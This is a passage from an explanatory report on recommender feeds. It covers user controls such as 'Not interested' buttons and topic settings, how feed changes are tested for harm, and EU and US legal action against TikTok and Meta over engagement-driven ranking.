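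Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That explains their response to the promise of recommendations less well, because the promise didn't mention any particular button. Ten minutes with an unfamiliar player may also differ from ordinary listening.

### A model of strategic users

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this behaviour as a game. The platform first fixes its rule for turning behaviour into recommendations, and the user then decides how to behave. A naive user clicks on whatever she would enjoy now. A strategic user chooses the pattern of clicks that gives her the best feed in the long run, which means maximising:

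long-run payoff = average enjoyment − λ × distance from her natural behaviour

Here λ is how much effort it takes her to behave unnaturally.

In the paper's main example, a film service has only three categories of user: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like both. Suppose half its films are horror and half are comedies, and a woman enjoys 80 percent of the horror films and 20 percent of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the service decides that she likes both and shows her equal numbers. She then clicks on 50 percent of its recommendations (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5). If she instead ignores every comedy, the service shows her almost nothing but horror, and she clicks on about 80 percent.

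The service benefits too, because it gets more clicks. But its log now shows that she never clicks on comedies. Suppose the service considers giving everyone a fixed feed, half horror and half comedy. Based on the log, it would predict that she clicks on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4 of the films. In fact she would click on 0.5, because her clicks would no longer affect the feed and she could stop avoiding comedies. The paper proves that such errors can reverse a decision, by leading a service to expect fewer clicks from a change that would increase them.

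Exploration, which corrects the estimate for an item that users haven't seen, doesn't help here, because she deliberately ignores a comedy when the service tests one on her. The service could track something harder to fake, such as how fast she scrolls, but users learn about that too and change how they scroll. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest removing the reason to pretend by offering several algorithms and better ways to give feedback. If the woman could ask for mostly horror with an occasional comedy, she could click on what she liked.

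### "Not interested" buttons

The weakest common control is a button that rejects one item. Some rankers, such as X's, predict whether a viewer will tap it, so each tap becomes another training example. But the viewer can't tell whether a tap will count against the post, the author or the subject.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested several ways of rejecting videos. In August 2022, their bots each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, such as antitheism or the political right, and then used one method 40 times to try to remove that subject. The table shows how the subject's share of homepage recommendations changed, averaged over the four subjects.

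| Method | Change in the subject's share |
|---|---|
| Tapping "Not interested" | −88% |
| Deleting videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Tapping "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliking videos already watched | −45% |
| Watching neutral news instead | −38% |
| Disliking recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refreshing the page | +32% |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" had significant effects on all four subjects. No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. However, the bots checked these only beside videos on the unwanted subject, where related suggestions were to be expected. The samples were also small, with 50 homepage recommendations for each method and subject.

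An earlier Mozilla experiment, which the paper summarises, tested the buttons with real users and found that "Don't recommend channel" worked best. Real users may reject one video on a subject and soon watch another on the same subject, which the bots never did.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people go back to watching. The researchers ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated phones and copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat identical accounts differently. In a first test, they copied an account that had watched many cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the next videos for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16 percent for copies that skipped them and 4.75 percent for copies that tapped "Not interested". The last group watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the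 tap must have counted for more than the viewing.

The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced videos on the subject significantly more than skipping did. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the subject and began to watch it again. Among accounts that had only skipped, 11 of 15 then got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, compared with five of 15 among those that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A user might want this for cooking, but someone trying to stop betting would probably want the earlier instruction to hold.

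These audits may already be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in how the bots behaved also affected the results.

### Topic settings

A topic setting lets a user reject or request a whole subject at once. On 3 June 2025, TikTok (2025) announced controls for how often each of more than ten broad topics, such as travel and sports, appears in the feed. The company says these controls "won't eliminate any topics entirely". It also announced new "Smart Keyword Filters", which are stricter because they are meant for content people don't want recommended at all. According to The Jerusalem Post, the filters also cover related words such as synonyms.

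Instagram's version, "Your Algorithm", shows users a list of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. Social Media Today reports that it began as a limited test in October 2025 and later reached all English-speaking users. On 10 June 2026, Instagram announced in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* that the tool now covers the main feed, Reels and Explore, and that one change applies to all three.

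*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta built a system that lists a person's interests. A language model proposes interests from the person's recent activity, and the system keeps those that enough of the activity supports. When 393 users checked their lists, they rated about 88.5 percent of the entries accurate. They most often rejected an entry because they had watched videos on the subject without being interested in it.

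Suppose a user adds painting to her interests. The system stores this request separately from the interests it infers, so her later viewing can't overwrite it. It runs extra searches for painting videos, gives them a temporary bonus in the ranking, and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It also counts how many she has recently seen, to avoid flooding her feed.

Meta measured what each part contributes by removing the parts one after another for random groups of users. Removing the ranking bonus lowered the share of new interests that produced a matching video on the same day by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the reserved places as well lowered it by another 11.1 points, and removing the extra searches too lowered it by another 13.7. So a control that changed only the ranker's scores would lose much of the effect.

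With all components enabled, the average user got at least one matching video the same day for 79.6 percent of new interests, which is a low bar. People liked the videos that matched their requests more often than other recommendations (11.55 percent against 9.90 percent), but spent 10 percent less time on each. A ranker that rewards viewing time could therefore gradually undo users' requests if the system didn't store them separately.

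The evidence on removing topics is more limited. Meta tested a stronger method that also demotes videos similar to those the user has rejected. Compared with the existing filter, it reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 percent on the same day and by 24 percent after 28 days. Guo and colleagues don't report what share still reappeared. If half had reappeared under the existing filter, a 24 percent reduction would leave 38 percent. All the reported figures come from Meta, whereas the independent audits of YouTube and TikTok tested older buttons.

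### Resetting the history

A reset deletes the history from which the system infers a person's interests but leaves the ranker unchanged, so the person gets roughly the feed of a new user. TikTok offers a reset, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from the YouTube bots that deleted their watch history one video at a time. Two of the four unwanted subjects disappeared from the homepage and a third fell to 4 percent, but antitheism fell only from 32 to 24 percent, which was not a significant change.

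The effect of a reset may not last if the person's habits stay the same. In the TikTok study, new accounts searched for a subject, watched 25 videos about it and then watched every video about it in their feed. The subject made up 38 to 45 percent of the next 200 videos, which would take 100 minutes to watch at 30 seconds each. A reset also deletes the interests a person wanted to keep.

### Plain-language instructions

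A button or a list of topics can't express a request such as "no health stories after midnight", though context can matter as much as subject. One of the 15 people interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) said that horror was awful at night, though they watched it during the day.

A language model can turn a user's written request into rules for finding, filtering and ranking posts. Instagram's tool accepts typed text but converts it into interests, and Meta's *User Control* describes a related control, "Dear Algo", in much the same way. Bonsai, a research system that *PILOT* (2025) discusses, goes further by turning a user's stated goals into a complete Bluesky feed and showing how it chose the posts. Its users valued this openness but found that building a feed took more effort than using an ordinary one.

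People also find it hard to describe what they want. Someone who asks for no politics may still want to know who is running for mayor. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model interview people about such gaps before building their Bluesky feeds. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from their own descriptions.

Instructions can also have too much or too little effect. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes keeping a log of everything a user has asked for, with "up" and "down" controls beside each request. A user who asked for more posts about foreign aid and then saw only those could use "down" to weaken that request without deleting it.

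### Choosing another feed or another ranker

Users can also replace the platform's ranking instead of adjusting it. A chronological feed removes both the ranker and the step that finds posts from strangers. Meta offers a feed of friends' updates on Facebook and lets people build feeds around topics or accounts on Threads. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already chosen a chronological feed, so a prominent switch can attract a sizeable minority. But on Facebook, the chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy material, which someone who only wanted less anger may not like.

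Third-party ranking gives users the most freedom, because someone other than the platform decides what the feed is for. Outsiders who build a feed on Bluesky can choose which posts to consider and how to order them, whereas browser extensions on other networks mostly reorder the posts the platform sends.

Outside rankers need some of the user's history to personalise a feed, which creates another copy of sensitive data. They also have to pay for their servers, and one funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to maximise viewing time.

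### Why controls often fail

Many people don't know that the controls exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44 percent didn't know about "Not interested", the most effective button in their test. About 65 percent didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". TikTok users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not interested". By June 2025, they had filtered more than 200 million keywords, only about one for every five of TikTok's billion monthly users.

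Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it, but they rated its effectiveness at only 3.4 out of 5. One reason may be that a few taps change little when a user has a long history. Suppose a ranker estimates a user's interest in cooking from the share of cooking clips she finishes, and counts one tap as 20 skipped clips. If she has finished 300 of 500, one tap lowers the estimate from 60 percent to about 58 percent, and she needs 25 taps to halve it. Real rankers may give more weight to taps and to recent behaviour. But the bots in the audits had short histories and rejected a subject dozens of times, so the buttons probably work more slowly for someone who has used an app for years than they did in the audits.

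Users also contradict themselves. In the two-selves model, a user's reflective self would ask for fewer celebrity clips, but their impulsive self would watch the next one to the end. A system that treats the latest behaviour as the best evidence will always give the viewing more weight than the request.

Some tastes are hard for one person to communicate to a recommender system. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a system that compresses everyone's preferences into a small set of numbers. If most users like popular items and the system explores little, the compression can discard the tastes of a minority, who then get popular items they don't like. A user in that minority can keep rejecting these items, but none of the numbers represents what they want. The paper studies when such users can improve their recommendations by acting together.

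### Control and responsibility

The best argument for user control is that it respects autonomy, because people can record how they want to change before the feed influences them. It also avoids the charge of paternalism, since each user decides what to see less of.

Critics object that controls let a company blame its users. If the man with insomnia keeps getting health stories at 3 a.m., the company can say he could have turned them off. But he is least able to search through menus when he most needs the setting, and a twelve-year-old may never look for it. Social Media Today made a milder version of this complaint, writing that Instagram's tool would give people "at least the illusion" of influence.

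Individual settings also do little about effects on society. Suppose all users see the same number of hostile posts, and 5 percent of them turn on a control that halves the number they see. The total number seen falls by only 2.5 percent, and creators have almost as much reason as before to write such posts. The users who turn on the control may also be the ones who needed it least.

Controls alone aren't enough, because most people will keep the default. A company therefore has to be able to defend the default for someone who never opens the settings. But even a good default can't account for someone having just given up betting or had a miscarriage, and people in those situations need a control that works.

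### What a good control requires

A control has to be visible where the problem occurs. Rejecting a single video needs a labelled button on that video. If someone rejects a second video on the same subject, the app could offer the topic settings so they can make a broader request.

An instruction should last until the user changes it. Meta keeps users' requests in a separate store, which shows that a large platform can make instructions last without retraining its ranker. If someone who asked for no cooking videos starts searching for recipes, they may have changed their mind, so the app should ask whether the instruction still applies instead of quietly dropping it.

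The control must also work everywhere recommendations appear. A person who removes a subject from the homepage will not be satisfied if it comes back beside the next video. Companies should publish how often rejected subjects reappear, because users can't tell what to expect from a relative improvement such as Meta's 24 percent. The European Commission has also made demands about TikTok's controls.

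Finally, users need to see whether their feedback changed the feed. A message such as "thanks for your feedback" confirms only that the app registered the tap. After a week, the app could report that betting videos had fallen from 12 percent of the feed to 1 percent, with a link to undo the change. If the share had stayed at 12 percent, the user would know to try a stronger control, and the company would have a record that the first one had failed.

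## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

Platforms test almost every change to a feed before they release it, mostly to see whether people use the app more. A team with a new ranker first checks its predictions against logged behaviour. If the predictions look better, the team runs an A/B test on perhaps 1 percent of users for a week or two. Managers look at viewing time, likes and return visits, along with a few warning signs such as crashes and complaints. If use goes up and the warning signs don't, they extend the ranker to everyone.

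### What a two-week test misses

Some effects are too slow to appear in two weeks. Suppose a new ranker immediately raises viewing time by 1 percent but also raises the share of users who quit each month from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. After two weeks, total viewing is still about 0.9 percent higher than in the control group. The lead lasts almost five months. After a year, total viewing is 1.4 percent lower. By then the company has long since released the ranker, and probably several more.

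A short test also misses effects that reach both groups, such as angrier posts from creators they share. A company can catch more of these effects by assigning whole towns to one ranker or the other, but the test then becomes much less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of users per town, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between towns. With 100 towns of 10,000 users each and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is about 101, so the million users provide about as much information as 9,900 people assigned individually. Popular creators also have followers in every town, so even this test would miss much of the creators' response.

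### Harm that an average conceals

Suppose a video app tests a new ranker on 100,000 people. With the old ranker, each of them saw ten videos a week about sadness or loneliness. With the new one, 99,000 people see nine and the other 1,000 see 109. The average hasn't changed:

0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 109 = 8.91 + 1.09 = 10

The median has fallen from ten to nine, which looks like a small improvement, and the engagement figures may look better still. If the average user used to watch for an hour a day and each of the 1,000 people now watches for an extra hour, total viewing rises by 1 percent, and the harm would count as a success. If the app has 50 million users, releasing the ranker would show half a million people about 16 sad videos a day.

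An ordinary survey might not reveal the problem either. Suppose 10 percent of users feel low on most days, and the new ranker raises the figure from 15 to 50 percent among the people it harms. The company surveys 2,000 people from the control group and 2,000 who use the new ranker. In the control sample, 200 say they feel low. The new ranker's sample includes about 20 of the people harmed, which raises its total to about 207. That difference of 7 is smaller than the difference of about 19 that chance alone typically produces.

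The company would do better to survey the people most at risk. Suppose half of those harmed come from the 2 percent of users who watched many sad videos before the test, and 20 percent of this subgroup feel low even with the old ranker. If the company surveys 2,000 of them from each test group, about 400 in the control group and 550 in the group with the new ranker will say they feel low. Chance alone typically produces a difference of only about 27, so the survey would clearly show the harm.

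The company has to pick the subgroup before the test starts. If it surveyed the people who saw many sad videos during the test, it would be comparing different kinds of people, because the two rankers show those videos to different users.

### Testing for harm

A better procedure starts with a written list of foreseeable harms. Engineers can't test for a harm described only as "mental health", so each entry should include who might be harmed, how the ranker could cause the harm and what the company will measure. For example, people recovering from an eating disorder might watch diet videos to the end, which leads the ranker to show them more. The company could measure how many diet videos such a person sees in a week.

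Engineers can first test the new ranker on simulated users, including some who behave like the people on the list. A bad result gives them a reason to stop before any real person uses it. A good result doesn't prove that the ranker is safe, because simulations rest on assumptions about behaviour, as the forecasts of preference shifts did.

The company then sets limits for the live test before anyone has seen the results, so that nobody can adjust the limits to let a profitable change pass. The table applies invented limits to the example.

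| Measure | Old ranker | New ranker | Highest value allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sad videos a week | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Share of users who see more than 50 a week | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of the at-risk subgroup who feel low on most days | 20% | 27.5% | 22% |

The ranker passes on the average but fails on the other two measures, so the company doesn't release it. Choosing the limits is a value judgement, and a limit of zero would block every ranker. Subgroup checks also raise false alarms. If a company checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5 percent significance level and the ranker harms none of them, the chance that at least one will seem to suffer is still about 64 percent. When a check raises an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the test on new people from that subgroup.

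After a release, the company can keep a small random group on the old ranker for a year or more. Comparing this holdout group with users on the new ranker would reveal the rise in quitting in the earlier example, much as long tests at Facebook and YouTube revealed the delayed benefits of quality measures. Surveying both groups every few months would show whether their sleep, mood or satisfaction had come to differ.

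Finally, an outside auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the result should check the work. The auditor can run test accounts, inspect the records and ask why a harm is missing from the list.

### When the control group is at risk

A holdout group is easy to justify when the company doesn't know whether a change is good, but much harder to justify when the change is a safety measure. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm so that it wouldn't flood people with harmful content, but kept about 15 million Americans, 10 percent of its US users, on the old version for up to a year. It wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential company document that Bloomberg obtained.

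The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. They found that 73 percent had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10 percent broke them. The document establishes that the company had a measure meant for this situation and withheld it from him "by design", but it can't establish whether the newer version would have saved him.

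Two US senators asked TikTok why it had put minors in such groups (Reddick, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, 2026). TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest heavily in safety. A New York lawsuit alleges that when some young people tried to turn on a safety feature, TikTok gave them a "placebo" that did nothing (The News International, *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments*, 2026). TikTok disputes this (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*, 2026).

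TikTok could have measured any loss of users from its safety change by testing it on far fewer people. If 80 percent of users return each week, comparing two groups of 1 million people would measure a change in that share to within about 0.1 percentage points. The company could also have left out minors and people who already watched a lot of distressing videos, and set a rule for ending the test early.

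### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires parts of this procedure. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | Who has it | What it means for a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All but the smallest platforms | Explain in the terms of service which criteria matter most in choosing recommendations, why, and how users can change them |
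| An option without profiling | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on a profile of the user |
| Risk assessment | Very large platforms | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect, examine risks to rights, elections, health and minors, among others |
| Mitigation | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and changing the recommender |
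| Independent audit | Very large platforms | Pay an outside auditor to check compliance every year |
| Access to data | Very large platforms | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks, and explain the recommender to regulators who ask |

The disclosure duty is fairly light. A platform can probably meet it with a few paragraphs about viewing time and likes, whereas X's August release included the weights. The option without profiling helps only the people who choose it, and it may not give them a better feed. On a video app it could show whatever is popular nearby, and Facebook's chronological feed also had drawbacks.

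The duties to assess and reduce risks matter more, because they apply to the default feed. Their weakness is that the platform writes its own assessment, so it decides which harms to list and whether to look beyond averages. An auditor checks this work, but the platform selects and pays the auditor. Access for researchers matters partly because it lets people whom the platform doesn't choose or pay ask questions that it left out. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can investigate whether an assessment was good enough.

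### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The case concerns what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which the feed keeps showing a person more of what they have watched, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Unlike in the YouTube studies, the term doesn't require the videos to become more extreme.

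Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials cited trends such as "what I eat in a day". They argue that one such video is harmless, but hundreds in a row can damage a young or vulnerable person. Moderation can't deal with this because no single video breaks a rule, and a moderator would have approved most of what Chase Nasca saw.

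The Commission alleges two failures. It found that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its algorithm could lead people into rabbit holes, although TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. It also found that TikTok's remedies don't work well enough:

- TikTok's method for adding variety doesn't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
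- Tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's request.

The independent audit of TikTok described earlier only partly supports the finding about the button, because the rejected topic came back in just a third of its tests.

According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Officials told reporters that they were challenging a business model and that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before.

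TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok doesn't publish its turnover, but for comparison, 6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

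Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence yet. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass. The investigators had internal documents and data, and they analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. That should be enough to show how often TikTok repeats a subject, but it is harder to show whether the repetition made anyone ill. The DSA requires a platform to look for such risks and deal with them, even without proof that any individual was harmed.

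#### Findings on addictive design

The Commission had already issued other preliminary findings in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)). It argued, in an announcement reproduced by IT-Online, that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode" and that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the harm. In July it preliminarily found that TikTok's accounts for minors weren't safe enough, partly because TikTok could recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user (European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)).

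The EU made a similar preliminary finding about design features on Facebook and Instagram that encourage addictive use, particularly by children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

These cases concern different parts of the same experience. Infinite scroll and autoplay make it easy to keep watching regardless of the content, while the ranker chooses each video. A company could add a pause after every twentieth video and still show a vulnerable user nothing but diet videos.

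### California's restriction on feeds for minors

California restricts personalised feeds for minors without trying to identify which ones are harmful. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) applies to "addictive feeds", defined as feeds that choose or order users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. A platform may not give such a feed to a user it knows is a minor unless a parent has verifiably consented. Platforms must also let parents limit the time a child spends on such a feed, with a default of one hour a day, and choose a non-personalised feed as the default. By January 2027, platforms will also have to assess whether users are minors.

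The law has exceptions for search results, private messages, and posts or creators that the user has expressly asked for. A 15-year-old without a parent's consent could still follow a woodworker and see that person's new videos, but TikTok couldn't infer an interest in woodworking and fill the feed with clips from creators the teenager doesn't follow.

Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court to block these provisions, arguing that they violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, writing that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Stanciuc thinks the ruling could be a template for other states (*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026).

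The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila declined to suspend the provisions during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would do them irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the appeals court to uphold the law, arguing that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)). These rulings concern whether to block the law while the case continues, so its constitutionality is still undecided.

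### The US trials over platform design

Americans have also sued platforms over harm they say the design has already caused. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have focused on features the companies built.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and blamed them for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The verdict was the second in two days in cases over addiction and endangerment (The Inquirer, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape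 legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026). Google replied that YouTube is a streaming platform, "not a social media site" (Good Morning America). Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

The jury considered the design or operation of whole platforms, so the verdict doesn't establish how much of the harm came from ranking. It also concerns one person. Still, it shows that jurors will accept evidence of what happened to a single heavy user, which averages leave out.

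A much larger case came to trial in a federal court in Oakland in August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children and hid the dangers. Meta tried to stop the trial with an appeal based on Section 230, but the appeals court dismissed it on 10 August (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026). The court said that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

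The trial ended without a verdict. On 26 August the states announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). According to court records, the sum was up to $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*), or about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

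Under the proposed settlement, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours, check ages more thoroughly, strengthen parental controls and limit features such as "like" counts. It will also add content controls against bullying and harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. These could change what a child's feed contains, but none of the measures Ortutay lists stops Meta from ranking by predicted engagement. The time cap does limit how much engagement Meta can get from a child through ranking, which may weaken its reason to keep that child watching.

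### The free-speech objection

The platforms argue that a feed is their own speech, even though other people made the posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions to remove or demote posts as protected editorial choices. It did not decide whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila held that California's law concerns feeds of this kind. He reasoned that a platform expresses a judgement when it bans hate speech, but not when it shows somebody cat videos because of what they watched before.

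The companies replied that moderation and personalisation are too closely connected to separate. Davila disagreed because the companies' systems first remove banned material and then rank what is left, and the law restricts only the personal data used in ranking. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert defends the companies, arguing that the feed people see blends moral judgements with predictions of interest. Calvert also doubts that a choice should need moral weight to count as speech.

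X's code partly supports each side. It has separate stages for filtering and scoring, as Davila supposed, but the scoring stage also includes judgements about quality, such as the penalty for repetition. The comparison with a mirror is also misleading, because staff at the company decide which of a user's interests the feed will reflect. A new weight on replies can reorder the feed even if the user's tastes stay the same.

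That doesn't settle the matter in the platforms' favour, because a decision can affect people without expressing anything. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till makes a choice that affects its customers, but few would call it a message. The main question is whether someone who chooses a rule for selecting speech is speaking, even if they don't know what it will select. If so, almost any regulation of ranking in the United States will have to pass a demanding constitutional test.

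Calvert also argues that the law makes it harder for minors to receive lawful speech they want. It does, because YouTube hosts 20 billion videos and a teenager who doesn't know what to search for will miss good ones. The law doesn't remove any videos, though, and minors can still search, follow creators or ask a parent. But it affects a teenager stuck in a run of diet videos and one who has just discovered astronomy equally. The EU's approach is better targeted in this respect, because it is based on how a feed affects people rather than whether it is personalised.

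### Can platforms comply?

In the TikTok case, the harm came from repetition, which is easy to count even if, as a company might argue, nobody can foresee which harmless videos will hurt someone. One official said that the investigators "had enough information without" the exact algorithm, and TikTok has all of its own data.

The demand to stop using viewing time raises a more serious difficulty, because platforms would know much less about new users. If a new user watches 100 videos and taps a button on two, a ranker that ignores viewing time has two pieces of evidence instead of 100, and the feed will probably be worse. Platforms can ask people about their interests when they join and survey them later. But the survey-based system Meta built for Reels predicts people's answers partly from how long they watch, so a strict ban on viewing time would rule out one of the better-tested ways of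 following stated preferences. It might be wiser to let platforms use viewing time as evidence, provided that their predictions agree with what users say and that an explicit request always overrides them.

A rule can also be too easy to satisfy. The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. A company could comply by giving survey predictions a weight of 5 percent, which might barely change the top of the feed. In the United States, the Kids Online Safety Act passed a Senate committee in August, but Reddick reported that it was unlikely to become law in the current session because legislators disagree about whether companies should have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

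Another problem with rules for minors is that a platform can't tell who is a minor without checking adults too. Every method of checking either collects more personal data or makes more mistakes. Limits on harm to any subgroup, like those in the table of release limits, avoid part of this problem because the company could apply them without knowing anybody's age. They would also protect vulnerable people of any age, whether 15 or 30.
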